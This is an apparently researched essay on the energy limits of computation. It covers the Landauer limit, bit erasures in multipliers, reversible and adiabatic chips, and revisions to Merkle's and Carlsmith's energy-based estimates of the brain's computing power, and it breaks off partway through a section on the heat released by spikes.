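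Wolpert complains of "a huge amount of confusion" between two kinds of reversibility. A step is logically reversible if you can always work out the input from the output. A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if it leaves total entropy unchanged. A step can have either property without the other. NOT is logically reversible, but an ordinary chip performs it by draining electric charge and wasting the energy. Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible, but a very slow erasure is nearly thermodynamically reversible, because the surroundings gain barely more entropy than the bit loses.

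In that case the energy can even be recovered in principle. Landauer pointed out that freshly reset bits, if left to become disordered again, would absorb heat and cool their surroundings. A suitable device could in principle turn that heat back into work. A computer's total energy use is therefore the Landauer minimum, which is recoverable in principle, plus the unrecoverable energy its hardware wastes by working irreversibly.

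### Bits erased by an 8-bit multiplication

Applying the limit to arithmetic requires knowing how many bits an operation erases, which depends on the circuit. Open Philanthropy calculated in its report on the brain that a multiplier that takes in two 8-bit numbers (16 bits in total) and keeps only an 8-bit result must erase at least 8 bits.

Keeping the full 16-bit product preserves more information, but not all of it. Of the 65,536 input pairs, 511 give zero, so identifying the inputs from a zero takes about nine more bits. Every other product comes from at most a few dozen pairs. In *Irreversible Bit Erasures in Binary Multipliers*, Hänninen, Takala and Lent use this worst case, n + 1 bits for n-bit numbers, as the minimum loss for any multiplier that discards its inputs.

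Real designs lose far more because they discard intermediate results. An 8-bit array multiplier works like long multiplication. It multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, using 64 AND gates, and then adds the 64 results. In the circuits that Hänninen and colleagues studied, each AND gate erases up to two bits, and its adder contains three gates that each erase up to two more. The total is up to 8 bits for each of the 64 results, or 512 bits. Designs that save space by reusing the same gates lose even more, about 1,000 bits in the worst case.

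Open Philanthropy uses a figure of 512 bit erasures for the most efficient current digital design, but that figure is a worst case, from 2011, for circuits made of quantum dots, a proposed replacement for transistors. Other ways of counting give both lower and higher figures. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) assumes one erasure per gate and counts 344 gates in a standard 8-bit multiplier. Open Philanthropy also cites an estimate of 3,000 transistors, which gives 3,000 erasures if each transistor involved erases a bit when it switches.

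| What the count assumes | Bits erased | Minimum heat at 300 K (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit result, inputs discarded | 8 | 2.3 × 10^-20 |
| Full product, worst case | 9 | 2.6 × 10^-20 |
| One erasure per gate | 344 | 9.9 × 10^-19 |
| Array multiplier, worst case | 512 | 1.5 × 10^-18 |
| One erasure per transistor | 3,000 | 8.6 × 10^-18 |

The range is wider still for a whole processor. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that a 64-bit step might erase as few as 64 bits, if it only overwrites one register, or as many as 4.3 billion, if every transistor on the chip discards a bit. Any estimate of how many operations per joule the Landauer limit allows therefore depends on an assumption about circuit design as well as physics.

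### Why fast, reliable switches cost more

The bead experiment came close to the limit by taking tens of seconds to erase each bit, while a chip has less than a billionth of a second. For slow erasures, halving the time roughly doubles the heat released above the minimum.

The need for reliability also raises the energy required. In Landauer's model, the computer switches a bit by making the desired valley deeper than the other by an energy E, but random thermal motion still leaves the particle in the wrong valley with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). Suppose a chip has ten billion transistors and a tenth of them switch a billion times a second, or 10^18 switches per second in total. Keeping errors down to one every four months requires an error rate of about one in 10^25, so E must be 58 kT, or 2.4 × 10^-19 joules, which is 83 times the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of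 CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed several such analyses and adopted a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch for the best possible conventional transistors, or roughly 10 to 350 times the limit.

A reliable bit needs this much energy to stand out from the noise, but the laws of physics do not require the computer to throw the energy away. If an erasure succeeds with probability p, the minimum heat is

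kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

according to a formula in *Designing Memory Bits with Dissipation lower than the Landauer's Bound* (2018). At p = 1 this is simply kT ln 2. Tolerating one failure in a hundred saves only 8%, so near-perfect reliability is cheap in principle. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* makes the same point, that a machine could recover the energy that represents a bit and lose only the Landauer minimum.

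The engineer Michael Frank, who has long worked on reversible computing, accepts this in theory. He says the higher figures describe conventional designs, which discard the signal's energy. Better procedures exist, but they take longer, and most analyses of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial. So 50 or 100 times the limit is a reasonable minimum for conventional switches, though the laws of physics don't require it.

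Ordinary chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. When a gate's output rises, a supply at a fixed voltage V charges a capacitance C, and the transistor turns ½CV² into heat. When the output falls, the charge drains to ground and the stored energy also becomes heat. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the energy of such a switch at about a million times the Landauer limit.

Slowing down an ordinary memory cell doesn't remove the whole gap either. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment on a silicon computer-memory cell, in which a transistor connects a small capacitor to a wire. The experimenters could detect single electrons on the capacitor. Even when they erased the bit so slowly that the time taken was effectively infinite, the cell used more than the minimum energy. It also became less efficient as they reduced the error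 rate. The cell did not start each erasure in equilibrium, so some energy was lost however slowly the rest of the process went.

### Computing without erasure

Another approach is to avoid erasing bits. Landauer considered this in 1961, describing a gate with three bits, p, q and r, that leaves p and q unchanged and flips r if both are 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up as p AND q. The inputs are still there, so the gate loses no information.

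But Landauer did not think a useful computer could work this way. Every AND would need a fresh bit set to 0, and a long program would fill the memory with intermediate results. Clearing them, or setting a long row of bits to 0 before the next program, would be the kind of erasure the machine was meant to avoid.

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid erasing its intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them. To calculate a AND b AND c, it starts with two blank bits, s and t. The first gate puts a AND b into s. The second puts s AND c, which is the answer, into t. Then the computer applies the first gate again. If a and b are both 1, this flips s from 1 back to 0. Otherwise s was already 0 and stays 0. The computer can now reuse s without having erased anything. This takes three gate operations instead of two. For a longer program, the computer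 runs the program forwards and saves every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backwards until only the input and the answer remain.

This simple version roughly doubles the running time, but it needs enough memory to record every step. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more time. The machine divides the program into segments and saves a snapshot after each one. It removes some snapshots early by recomputing each from the one before it and cancelling the two copies. For a program of 1,024 segments, keeping every snapshot until the end takes 2,047 runs of a segment. With room for only 63 snapshots, it takes 3,969 runs, and with room for 11, it takes 59,049. Riedel puts the slowdown for large computations at a factor of two to three at worst, which fits the versions that use plenty of memory.

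Landauer came round to Bennett's view. Landauer (1991), in *Information is physical*, stated that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step.

### Does resetting the machine cancel the saving?

Wolpert argues that reversible logic does not avoid the limit, at least for a computer that someone wants to reuse. He says the user must erase everything the machine stored along the way to return it to its starting state, and must also erase the old input to make room for a new one, which cancels the saving. He adds that physicists who work on the thermodynamics of computation now largely ignore reversible logic because they think it won't work.

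Riedel accepts that inputs and outputs have to be erased, but he considers the energy this takes small, because most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate results, often exponentially more. Multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, is a typical calculation in AI. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of 8-bit entries, the inputs take up 16 million bits and the output about 26 million. The calculation involves a billion multiplications, and at 512 erasures each, a conventional design would erase about 5 × 10^11 bits. A reversible machine would erase only the inputs and output, about 42 million bits, which is about 12,000 times fewer.

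Riedel's argument is stronger for long calculations, because Wolpert overlooks that Bennett's method clears the intermediate results by undoing them. Wolpert's objection does hold for short operations such as a single AND, which have almost no intermediate results to clear. It also holds if the comparison is with an ideal machine that carries out the whole calculation in a single thermodynamically reversible process, since the minimum energy for that process depends only on the entropy of the inputs and outputs. But real chips work gate by gate, and the information lost at each gate requires energy that the ideal process would not need.

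Riedel thinks it isn't worth making current computers' logic reversible to save less than one kT per bit, because they waste thousands of kT or more per operation. Thornton replies that the saving is much larger in circuits built to recover their energy.

### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

Engineers call such circuits adiabatic. Instead of connecting a gate to a fixed voltage, they raise the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage across the transistor stays small and little energy turns into heat. If the rise takes a time t, much longer than RC, where R is the resistance of the path, the loss is

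E = (RC/t) CV²

Charging over a time t of 10RC loses a fifth of the ½CV² that a conventional gate loses, and charging over 100RC loses a fiftieth. The voltage then falls just as gradually, and the charge flows back into the supply.

The charge can return only if the circuit has a path for it, and Thornton explains that this path exists only if the circuit undoes the computation that set the bit. A gate that erases the bit has to release its charge all at once, which dissipates about CV² instead of kT ln 2. Reversible logic therefore starts to save energy at about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit.

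These circuits have drawbacks. Transistors leak current all the time, so beyond a certain point slowing them further wastes more energy than it saves. Most designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also need several rising and falling supply voltages in a fixed sequence, and the generator that produces these can waste as much energy as the logic saves.

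Running slowly is less of a problem for AI, because many chips can share the work. A reversible chip running at half speed loses half as much energy per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it needs a quarter of the power. Two of these chips together match the original speed at half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley, who calculated the exact relation between heat and speed, co-founded Vaire Computing to build reversible chips, and that Frank works with her there.

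According to Vaire, early tests suggested its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn, 2025, in Fortune). Its first test chip, Ice River, has so far saved less. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit, which agrees with that figure, and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors, a saving of 44%. The chip ran at 500 megahertz. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the part that recycles the energy and had kept the logic simple and unoptimised. Peddie's 2026 profile, *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, says the company's chips are still proofs of concept. Vaire expects all computation to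 be reversible in 15 years.

Thornton also found few software tools that automatically turn an ordinary circuit into a reversible one, and none designed directly to reduce energy use, so he wrote one and released it in August 2026. He expects adiabatic circuits to suit highly repetitive work, such as the arithmetic in AI accelerators, rather than general-purpose processors.

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, and many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between cycles, because they waste too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors, which have to be kept very cold. He estimates that one layer of them would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, while a high-end AI chip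 such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

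## Merkle's estimate from the energy of a nerve impulse

Merkle's estimate is based on the anatomy of nerve fibres, unlike the Landauer limit. He divided the brain's power by the energy a nerve impulse needs to travel one millimetre to find the greatest total distance the brain's impulses can travel in a second.

### The energy of one millimetre

Merkle began with the textbook figure of 25 watts for the whole brain. Much of this power does not go to useful computation, so he rounded it down to 10 watts.

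An axon's membrane acts as a capacitor because it keeps charges apart. Its capacitance, in farads, is the charge it holds per volt. Nerve membrane has a capacitance of about a millionth of a farad per square centimetre. Merkle assumed that each gap in the myelin, called a node of Ranvier, is 2 micrometres long and has 30 square micrometres of membrane, which gives 3 × 10^-13 farads. The myelinated stretch to the next node is 500 times longer, but myelin lowers the capacitance per square micrometre by a factor of about 250. The stretch therefore has twice the capacitance of the node, and together they have 9 × 10^-13 farads.

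To the resting voltage of 60 millivolts Merkle added another 50, because sodium is more concentrated outside the axon, which pushes sodium ions inwards about as strongly as 50 millivolts would. The total is 0.11 volts. The energy in the capacitor is then

½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

A passing impulse discharges the capacitor and the cell recharges it, which takes 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre. Merkle called each one-millimetre step a Ranvier op. Ten watts can power 2 × 10^15 of them per second. He considered this an upper bound because thicker axons, and axons without myelin, use more energy.

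Merkle's node is too big. With 30 square micrometres of membrane in a length of 2 micrometres, it would have to be almost 5 micrometres thick. The median axon in the white matter of the human cortex is only 0.6 to 1 micrometre thick, according to *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*. But this makes little difference to the energy per millimetre, which would fall by only a third even if the nodes used no energy, because two-thirds of the capacitance is in the myelinated stretch. A thinner axon has less surface there, but if its myelin is thinner in proportion, each square micrometre holds more charge, and the two effects cancel.

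A larger correction comes from how cells power the recharging. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, and use one ATP for every three sodium ions they push out. Charging 9 × 10^-13 farads to 0.11 volts takes about 620,000 sodium ions. Some potassium flows out while the sodium is still flowing in, so the axon has to let in more sodium than this minimum. Early energy budgets used four times the minimum, based on measurements on squid. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used a factor of 1.24 for the cortex, and the recent review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* also gives an excess of about 25%. Merkle had assumed no excess, which is closer to these figures than the factor of four in the early budgets that followed his estimate.

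With that factor, a millimetre takes about 256,000 ATP. Each ATP releases 0.4 electronvolts, or 6.4 × 10^-20 joules, according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), so the total is 1.6 × 10^-14 joules. This is three times Merkle's figure, well within his order-of-magnitude margin of error.

Impulses need much more energy to travel along axons without myelin. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that the average neuron in the human cortex has 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter, about 0.3 micrometres thick, and assumed that none of it had myelin. Despite being so thin, a millimetre of this axon has ten times the capacitance of Merkle's myelinated millimetre. With the corrected sodium factor, an impulse needs about 1.6 × 10^-13 joules to cross it, thirty times Merkle's figure.

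### From distance to synapses

To compare Ranvier ops, which are distances, with synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. Neuroscience textbooks did not normally give this figure, so he estimated it from the speed of human vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Crossing a synapse takes about a millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in sequence. In that time it probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. This gives one synapse per millimetre, so one Ranvier op is about one synapse operation.

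This is the weakest step in the calculation. A hundred synapses is the upper limit, since their one-millisecond delays would take up all the available time and leave none for the signal to travel. Merkle's larger error was to count synapses along a single path. A spike travels down every branch of an axon and reaches thousands of synapses at once. Lennie's figures for the average cortical neuron are 17,500 synapses and 100 millimetres of axon, or 175 synapses per millimetre.

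Correcting this step alone would make the estimate worse. Multiplying 2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops by 175 gives 3.5 × 10^17 synapse operations per second, and the synapses would need well over a thousand watts. Merkle's calculation includes the energy to move an impulse along an axon but omits the energy used when the impulse reaches the synapses, which is most of the total.

### Merkle's cross-checks

Merkle compared his result with two estimates that don't depend on energy. One was his synapse count multiplied by ten impulses per second, which gives 10^16 operations per second, five times the energy estimate.

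The other scales up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood the retina relatively well, so Merkle could estimate how much arithmetic it would take to do the same job. The retina's output comes mainly from ganglion cells, most of which detect edges and spots by comparing the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. Merkle assumed that each comparison takes about 100 additions and that each cell makes 100 comparisons per second, which gives 10,000 additions per second per cell. The optic nerve has about a million axons, so the whole retina performs 10^10 additions per second. The retina has about 10^8 nerve cells, and Merkle's source put the brain at 10^10 to 10^12. With 100 to 10,000 times as many cells, the brain should perform 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a similar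 figure in the same way.

Most of that hundredfold range comes from uncertainty about the number of neurons, and that uncertainty is now much smaller. With 86 billion neurons, the brain has 860 times as many as the retina, and the estimate is about 9 × 10^12. But scaling by the number of neurons counts them all equally, which makes it a poor measure of how much work a piece of brain does. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. According to Howarth and colleagues, each granule cell receives only about four excitatory inputs, while a cortical neuron receives thousands.

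The retina method estimates how much arithmetic would reproduce what a piece of tissue achieves, whereas the energy and synapse methods count physical events in the tissue. Merkle pointed out that an addition seems more powerful than a synapse operation, so it is not surprising that the brain can do fewer additions. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later published Carlsmith's estimates using the same approach, under the name "functional method".

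Merkle concluded that the brain has a raw computing power of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. The upper end is the estimate from the synapse count, and the lower end is in the middle of the range estimated from the retina, so the width of his range comes from these cross-checks rather than the energy calculation.

### How much energy goes into signals?

Neuroscientists have since drawn up detailed budgets of the brain's energy. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) published the first influential one, *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They added up the ions that cross a neuron's membrane in each process and converted the total to ATP. In this rodent budget, spikes used 47% of signalling energy, the currents that transmitters set off in receiving cells used 34%, and resting potentials used 13%. After Howarth and colleagues corrected the sodium factor, spikes fell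 to 21%, the currents in receiving cells rose to 50% and resting potentials rose to 20%. The rest goes to releasing and recycling transmitters.

These shares vary between parts of the brain. In the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues estimate that resting potentials take 54% of signalling energy, because the tiny granule cells have long axons to keep charged. In white matter, which is mostly myelinated axons, impulses take less than 1% of the energy, according to *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases*. Myelin saves the axon energy, but the cells that make it use energy to maintain their own resting potentials, as *The node of Ranvier in CNS pathology* notes.

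Merkle's allowance of 10 watts for useful work now looks generous. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), a paper on simulated neurons, traces what happens to the energy in the brain's glucose. About 11% of the glucose goes unburned, 8.9 watts turn into heat while cells make ATP, and about 6.2 watts are left in the ATP. Of this, 3.1 watts go to the grey matter of the cortex and 1.85 watts to white matter. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* gives higher ATP figures of 9.6 watts for the brain and 4.4 for the cortex. Both totals for the brain are below Merkle's 10 watts, even though they include the energy cells need to stay alive.

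These figures also allow a direct test of Merkle's example of 2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops. If impulses use less than 1% of white matter's 1.85 watts, and each millimetre an impulse travels uses 1.6 × 10^-14 joules, white matter carries out at most about 10^12 Ranvier ops per second. The brain has enough power for far more myelinated signalling than this, but it uses the energy elsewhere.

### How often can a neuron fire?

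Lennie used the budget to calculate how often the average cortical neuron can fire. The human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP per minute. Blocking the sodium pumps with a poison cuts the energy use of brain tissue by about half, so the pumps must use about 1.7 × 10^21 ATP per minute. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves roughly 4 × 10^20 for spikes and their effects. A single spike in a human neuron uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP, nearly all of it for pumping. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, the remainder is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds.

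On these figures, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 per second would make it use more than the whole body does. Merkle assumed ten per second in his cross-check. Individual neurons can fire much faster than the average, up to 100 times a second for short periods, but only a few can do so at once. Lennie calculated that the cortex can support a burst of ten spikes in 200 milliseconds in only one neuron in 312.

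Lennie's figure of 0.16 is sensitive to his assumptions because it comes from subtracting one large number from another. In his supplement, the rate falls to 0.02 if the pumps take 40% of the energy instead of 50%, and rises to 0.30 if they take 60%. This contradicts his claim that no single uncertainty has much effect. When he chose all the doubtful values to favour more spikes, he got 0.94. The later correction to the sodium factor would raise his central figure only to about 0.22.

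Sources disagree about how much of the brain's energy goes to signalling. Lennie's energy budget attributes about 14% of the cortex's energy use to spikes and their effects, while that of Howarth and colleagues attributes 60%. *The restless brain* gives 60 to 80% for signalling in the whole brain, but advises caution about the basis for this figure. *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells* (2021) argues instead that neurons use energy mainly to maintain their state, on the grounds that their consumption hardly changes with activity.

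That inference is weak, because a brain at rest is still signalling. More direct evidence comes from Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018), who compared an energy budget with magnetic resonance measurements of the brain's chemistry in *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*. They estimated that neurons in the awake human cortex send about 1.2 signals per second, a quarter of the rate in rats. This estimate is seven times Lennie's but still far below ten per second, and it is more reliable than Lennie's because it isn't a small remainder.

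William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the budget differently, separating computation from communication. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), they counted spikes and transmitter release as communication. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts of ATP and communication at 3.5 watts. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had earlier put communication at 99.998% of a neuron's energy use.

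A Ranvier op is communication, so the figure to put in place of Merkle's 10 watts is 3.5 watts. Using the 0.1 watts for computation would wrongly imply that the brain does a hundredth of the work he estimated. The audit supports Merkle's judgement that moving signals is the brain's largest use of energy. But there is no agreed share of that energy for "useful computation", because Levy and Calvert count as overhead what Merkle counts as the brain's basic operation.

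### The sum with newer figures

Lennie's figures give the energy of a synaptic signal directly, so the calculation no longer needs a guess about distance. When a neuron fires, its spike reaches 17,500 synapses, and Lennie assumed that half of them release transmitter. The currents in the receiving cells use 1.2 × 10^9 ATP, and releasing and recycling the transmitter uses another 2.1 × 10^8. Lennie estimated that moving the spike through the neuron uses 9.2 × 10^8 ATP, but the corrected sodium factor lowers this to about 2.9 × 10^8. The total is then 1.7 × 10^9 ATP, or 1.1 × 10^-10 joules. Dividing this by the 17,500 synapses gives about 6 × 10^-15 joules for each signal that arrives.

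Merkle's figure of 5 × 10^-15 joules per synapse operation was almost exactly right, but only because two errors happened to cancel. For each operation, he counted the energy needed to send a spike along a whole millimetre of well-insulated axon and left out the energy used by the synapse itself. In the cortex, each synapse's share of the energy for the spike's travel is only about 10^-15 joules, and the synapse itself uses another 5 × 10^-15 joules.

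The physicist Karlheinz Meier's estimate is also close to this. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), an essay by Anders Sandberg, reports that Meier put the energy of a synaptic transmission at 10^-14 joules. Lennie's figures give the same amount per release of transmitter, which happens at half of the synapses that a spike reaches.

The power available is much less certain than the energy per signal. If 60% of the cortex's 3.1 watts of ATP goes into spikes and their effects, as in the energy budget of Howarth and colleagues, the cortex can send 3 × 10^14 synaptic signals per second. With Lennie's estimate of about 14%, it can send 7 × 10^13. The 60% figure comes from applying a budget for rats to people, which is another source of error. Even if all 6.2 watts of the brain's ATP went into signals, leaving none for cell maintenance, the brain could send only 10^15 per second, half of Merkle's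 maximum.

| | Merkle (1989) | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Power for signals | 10 W | 0.4 to 1.9 W (cortex) |
| Energy per synaptic signal | 5 × 10^-15 J | 6 × 10^-15 J |
| Synaptic signals per second, from energy | 2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 (cortex) |
| Number of synapses | 10^15 | 2 to 3 × 10^14 |
| Average firing rate per second | 10 | 0.16 to 1.2 |

Counting synapses now gives a similar answer. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and gets 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second. Combining Yu and colleagues' rate of 1.2 spikes per second with Lennie's numbers of neurons and synapses gives 4 × 10^14.

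The lower synapse count also fits the brain's energy supply better than Merkle's 10^15 does. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and finds 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At that rate, 10^15 synapses would need 10 to 18 watts of ATP, more than the entire brain has. Lennie's numbers imply that one release of transmitter uses about 160,000 ATP, so 160,000 to 280,000 per second would allow each synapse one or two releases per second at most.

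Merkle's range of 10^13 to 10^16 therefore still contains the best estimates, but its upper end is too high. Sending 10^16 synaptic signals per second would require about 60 watts from ATP, ten times what the brain has available.

### A limit on neurons

Merkle's maximum would be higher if axons had thicker myelin or signalled at a lower voltage. Since the energy is ½CV², halving the voltage would allow four times as many Ranvier ops. Myelin thickness and signal voltage evolved with the materials available to cells and are not fixed by thermodynamics. A machine can send signals in other ways, such as electrons in a wire or light in a fibre.

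At body temperature, a Ranvier op uses about 1.7 million times the Landauer limit because it moves so many ions. Moving one sodium ion across 0.11 volts takes only about 4 kT, which is six times the Landauer limit, but charging a millimetre of axon takes more than half a million ions. The calculation therefore doesn't set a minimum on the energy a machine needs to send a signal or to think.

### A desktop with the power of a trillion people

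Merkle expected engineers to soon build hardware that could perform more raw operations per second than the brain, and mentioned the TF-1, a parallel computer at IBM with a planned speed of 10^12 FLOP/s. He wrote that software remained a major challenge. He predicted that "mature nanotechnology", meaning machinery built with atomic precision, would eventually put 10^25 gate operations per second into a desktop computer, which with the right software would match the abilities of a billion to a trillion people.

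The number of people comes from dividing 10^25 by his estimate for the brain. Dividing by 10^16 gives a billion, and dividing by 10^13 gives a trillion. This treats one gate operation as equal to one brain operation, which favours the machine, because a gate handles only one or two bits, while a synapse passes on a signal of variable strength and the retina estimate counts whole additions. If imitating each brain operation took an 8-bit multiplication with 344 gates, the desktop would match 3 million to 3 billion people. It would still be an extraordinary machine, so the forecast doesn't depend on how many gate operations equal one brain operation.

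Energy is a more serious problem. If each gate operation erases one bit, a desktop performing 10^25 operations per second at room temperature must release at least 10^25 × 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per second, or 29 kilowatts. This is as much as ten kitchen sockets can supply, and it assumes that every erasure uses only the minimum energy, known as the Landauer limit. With conventional switches that use 50 to 100 times this limit, the desktop would need 1.4 to 2.9 megawatts. With present-day switches, which use about a million times the limit, it would need 29 gigawatts, the output of about thirty large nuclear reactors.

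A desktop that draws 500 watts could lose no more than 5 × 10^-23 joules per gate operation, or one fifty-seventh of the Landauer limit. Even with perfect hardware, it could erase only one bit for every 57 gate operations, so nearly all of its logic would have to be reversible. Merkle's article does not mention this requirement, though Landauer and Bennett had published the physics long before.

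## What the brain's power supply implies about its computation

Merkle divided the brain's power by the energy of a nerve impulse, so his answer depends on the anatomy of axons. Dividing by the Landauer limit instead requires no anatomy at all. Carlsmith tried this in his report for Open Philanthropy, which looked for an amount of computing that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform. He called it the limit method, and it has three steps:

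1. A brain that uses 20 watts at 310 kelvin can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
2. Matching the brain's abilities takes no more than one FLOP for each bit it erases.
3. So 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

Physics limits how many bits the brain can erase per second on its power supply. The conversion of one FLOP per bit does not follow from physics, so the conclusion is only as strong as the arguments for that conversion.

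### The cap on erasures

At body temperature, erasing a bit releases at least 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing the brain's 20 joules per second by this gives a limit of 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, which Carlsmith rounds up. This limit is generous because it assumes that all the energy goes to erasure, whereas loose estimates in the Open Philanthropy report attribute 40% of the brain's energy to tasks other than signalling. If only the 6.2 watts that end up in ATP can drive computation, the limit falls to about 2 × 10^21. These corrections are small compared with the other uncertainties in the argument.

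Cold weather doesn't raise the cap on the brain's computation. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the relevant temperature is that of the skull and blood, because the brain's entropy has to leave through them. To take advantage of colder surroundings, the brain would need some exotic link to them, for example through electromagnetic waves.

Wolpert raised subtler problems in his conversation with Open Philanthropy. The Landauer limit applies to the drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, but the brain constantly takes in new information and runs many computations at once, while its total entropy hardly changes. Its bits are also correlated over long distances. If two bits always match, they hold only one bit of information between them, and a suitable device could clear both with the minimum energy needed to clear one. Wolpert thinks a rigorous calculation would take a large research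 project. Dividing the brain's power by the Landauer limit does work for a toy brain that takes in one input at a time, computes an answer and moves on to the next.

### From erased bits to FLOPs

Nobody knows whether the brain's operations resemble a chip's, but if they did, the cap on erasures would also limit how many multiplications the brain could perform. An 8-bit multiplication takes at least eight erasures, which would allow at most 9 × 10^20 multiplications per second. In the worst case, an array multiplier takes 512, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19.

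Carlsmith illustrates the gap by adding mortar to his comparison of bricks and a steel bridge. FLOPs are the bricks, bit erasures are the mortar, and the brain is an old bridge whose material is unknown. Each brick takes a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to match it. If it is steel, the amount of mortar doesn't show how many bricks are needed, because a steel beam that replaces many bricks may need hardly any mortar.

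Some calculations take a lot of work without requiring any erasure. The philosopher David Wallace suggested to Carlsmith the example of splitting a number into its two prime factors. The number and its pair of primes determine each other, so no information has to be lost, but factoring a large number still takes an enormous number of FLOPs.

A glass of water at room temperature, for example, gives off no net heat, so under the Landauer limit it can't erase any information. Yet simulating each of its roughly 10^25 molecules would take more than 10^25 FLOPs per time step. The heat an object releases can therefore limit, at most, the computing needed to reproduce the useful part of what it does, not the computing needed to simulate it in full.

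Converting bit erasures to FLOPs in this way assumes that useful steps in the brain erase at least one bit each on average, and that one FLOP is enough to replace each step. The second assumption looks fairly safe because a FLOP is a large operation. Even an 8-bit multiplication takes 344 logic gates. Riedel suggested counting logic operations instead of FLOPs, since they are closer in size to a single erasure. If one gate could replace each one-bit step, the brain's 7 × 10^21 steps would amount to only 2 × 10^19 8-bit multiplications.

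### Does thinking require erasure?

The claim that useful steps erase bits is harder to support. One set of arguments for it concerns the brain's algorithms. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the programs people write constantly take irreversible steps, with some exceptions such as the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. He also pointed out that the brain reduces enormous inputs to simple answers. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry information about it to the eye, but the brain only has to decide whether to dodge left or right, and the rest of the information has to go somewhere.

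Riedel also uses factoring, but to argue that computation erases bits. With ordinary irreversible steps, the number of operations needed to find the factors grows exponentially with the number of digits, and those operations erase bits. Wallace's use of the example assumes a reversible machine, while Riedel's assumes an irreversible one. The dispute is about which kind of machine the brain resembles.

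The physicist Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University, gave a more direct argument in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). He expects computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation, rather than do a long series of complicated things with one bit before erasing it. A system could transform a whole image many times without losing information, but Kaplan thinks this would raise the computing required by only a small factor.

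Carlsmith adds that a neuron's voltage resets routinely. If the voltage carries information, each reset probably destroys some of it.

Apart from Kaplan's, these arguments show that the brain probably erases many bits, but the exchange rate requires a ratio of erasures to useful operations. A brain that erased 10^20 bits per second while carrying out 10^24 useful reversible steps would still discard most of the information it took in, as Riedel says it must. Kaplan's argument addresses the ratio but rests on intuition about small operations in general. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, also warned against treating erasure as the default. If evolution had access to useful reversible mechanisms, brains may have relied on them from the start. Carlsmith calls the algorithmic arguments plausible but not obviously decisive.

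### The heat from spikes and molecules

Another set of arguments concerns the brain's hardware. A reversible algorithm saves energy only if the hardware running it wastes almost no energy. For the brain to do more than one FLOP's worth of useful work per 0.69 kT (the Landauer limit), at least some of its operations would have to release less heat than that.

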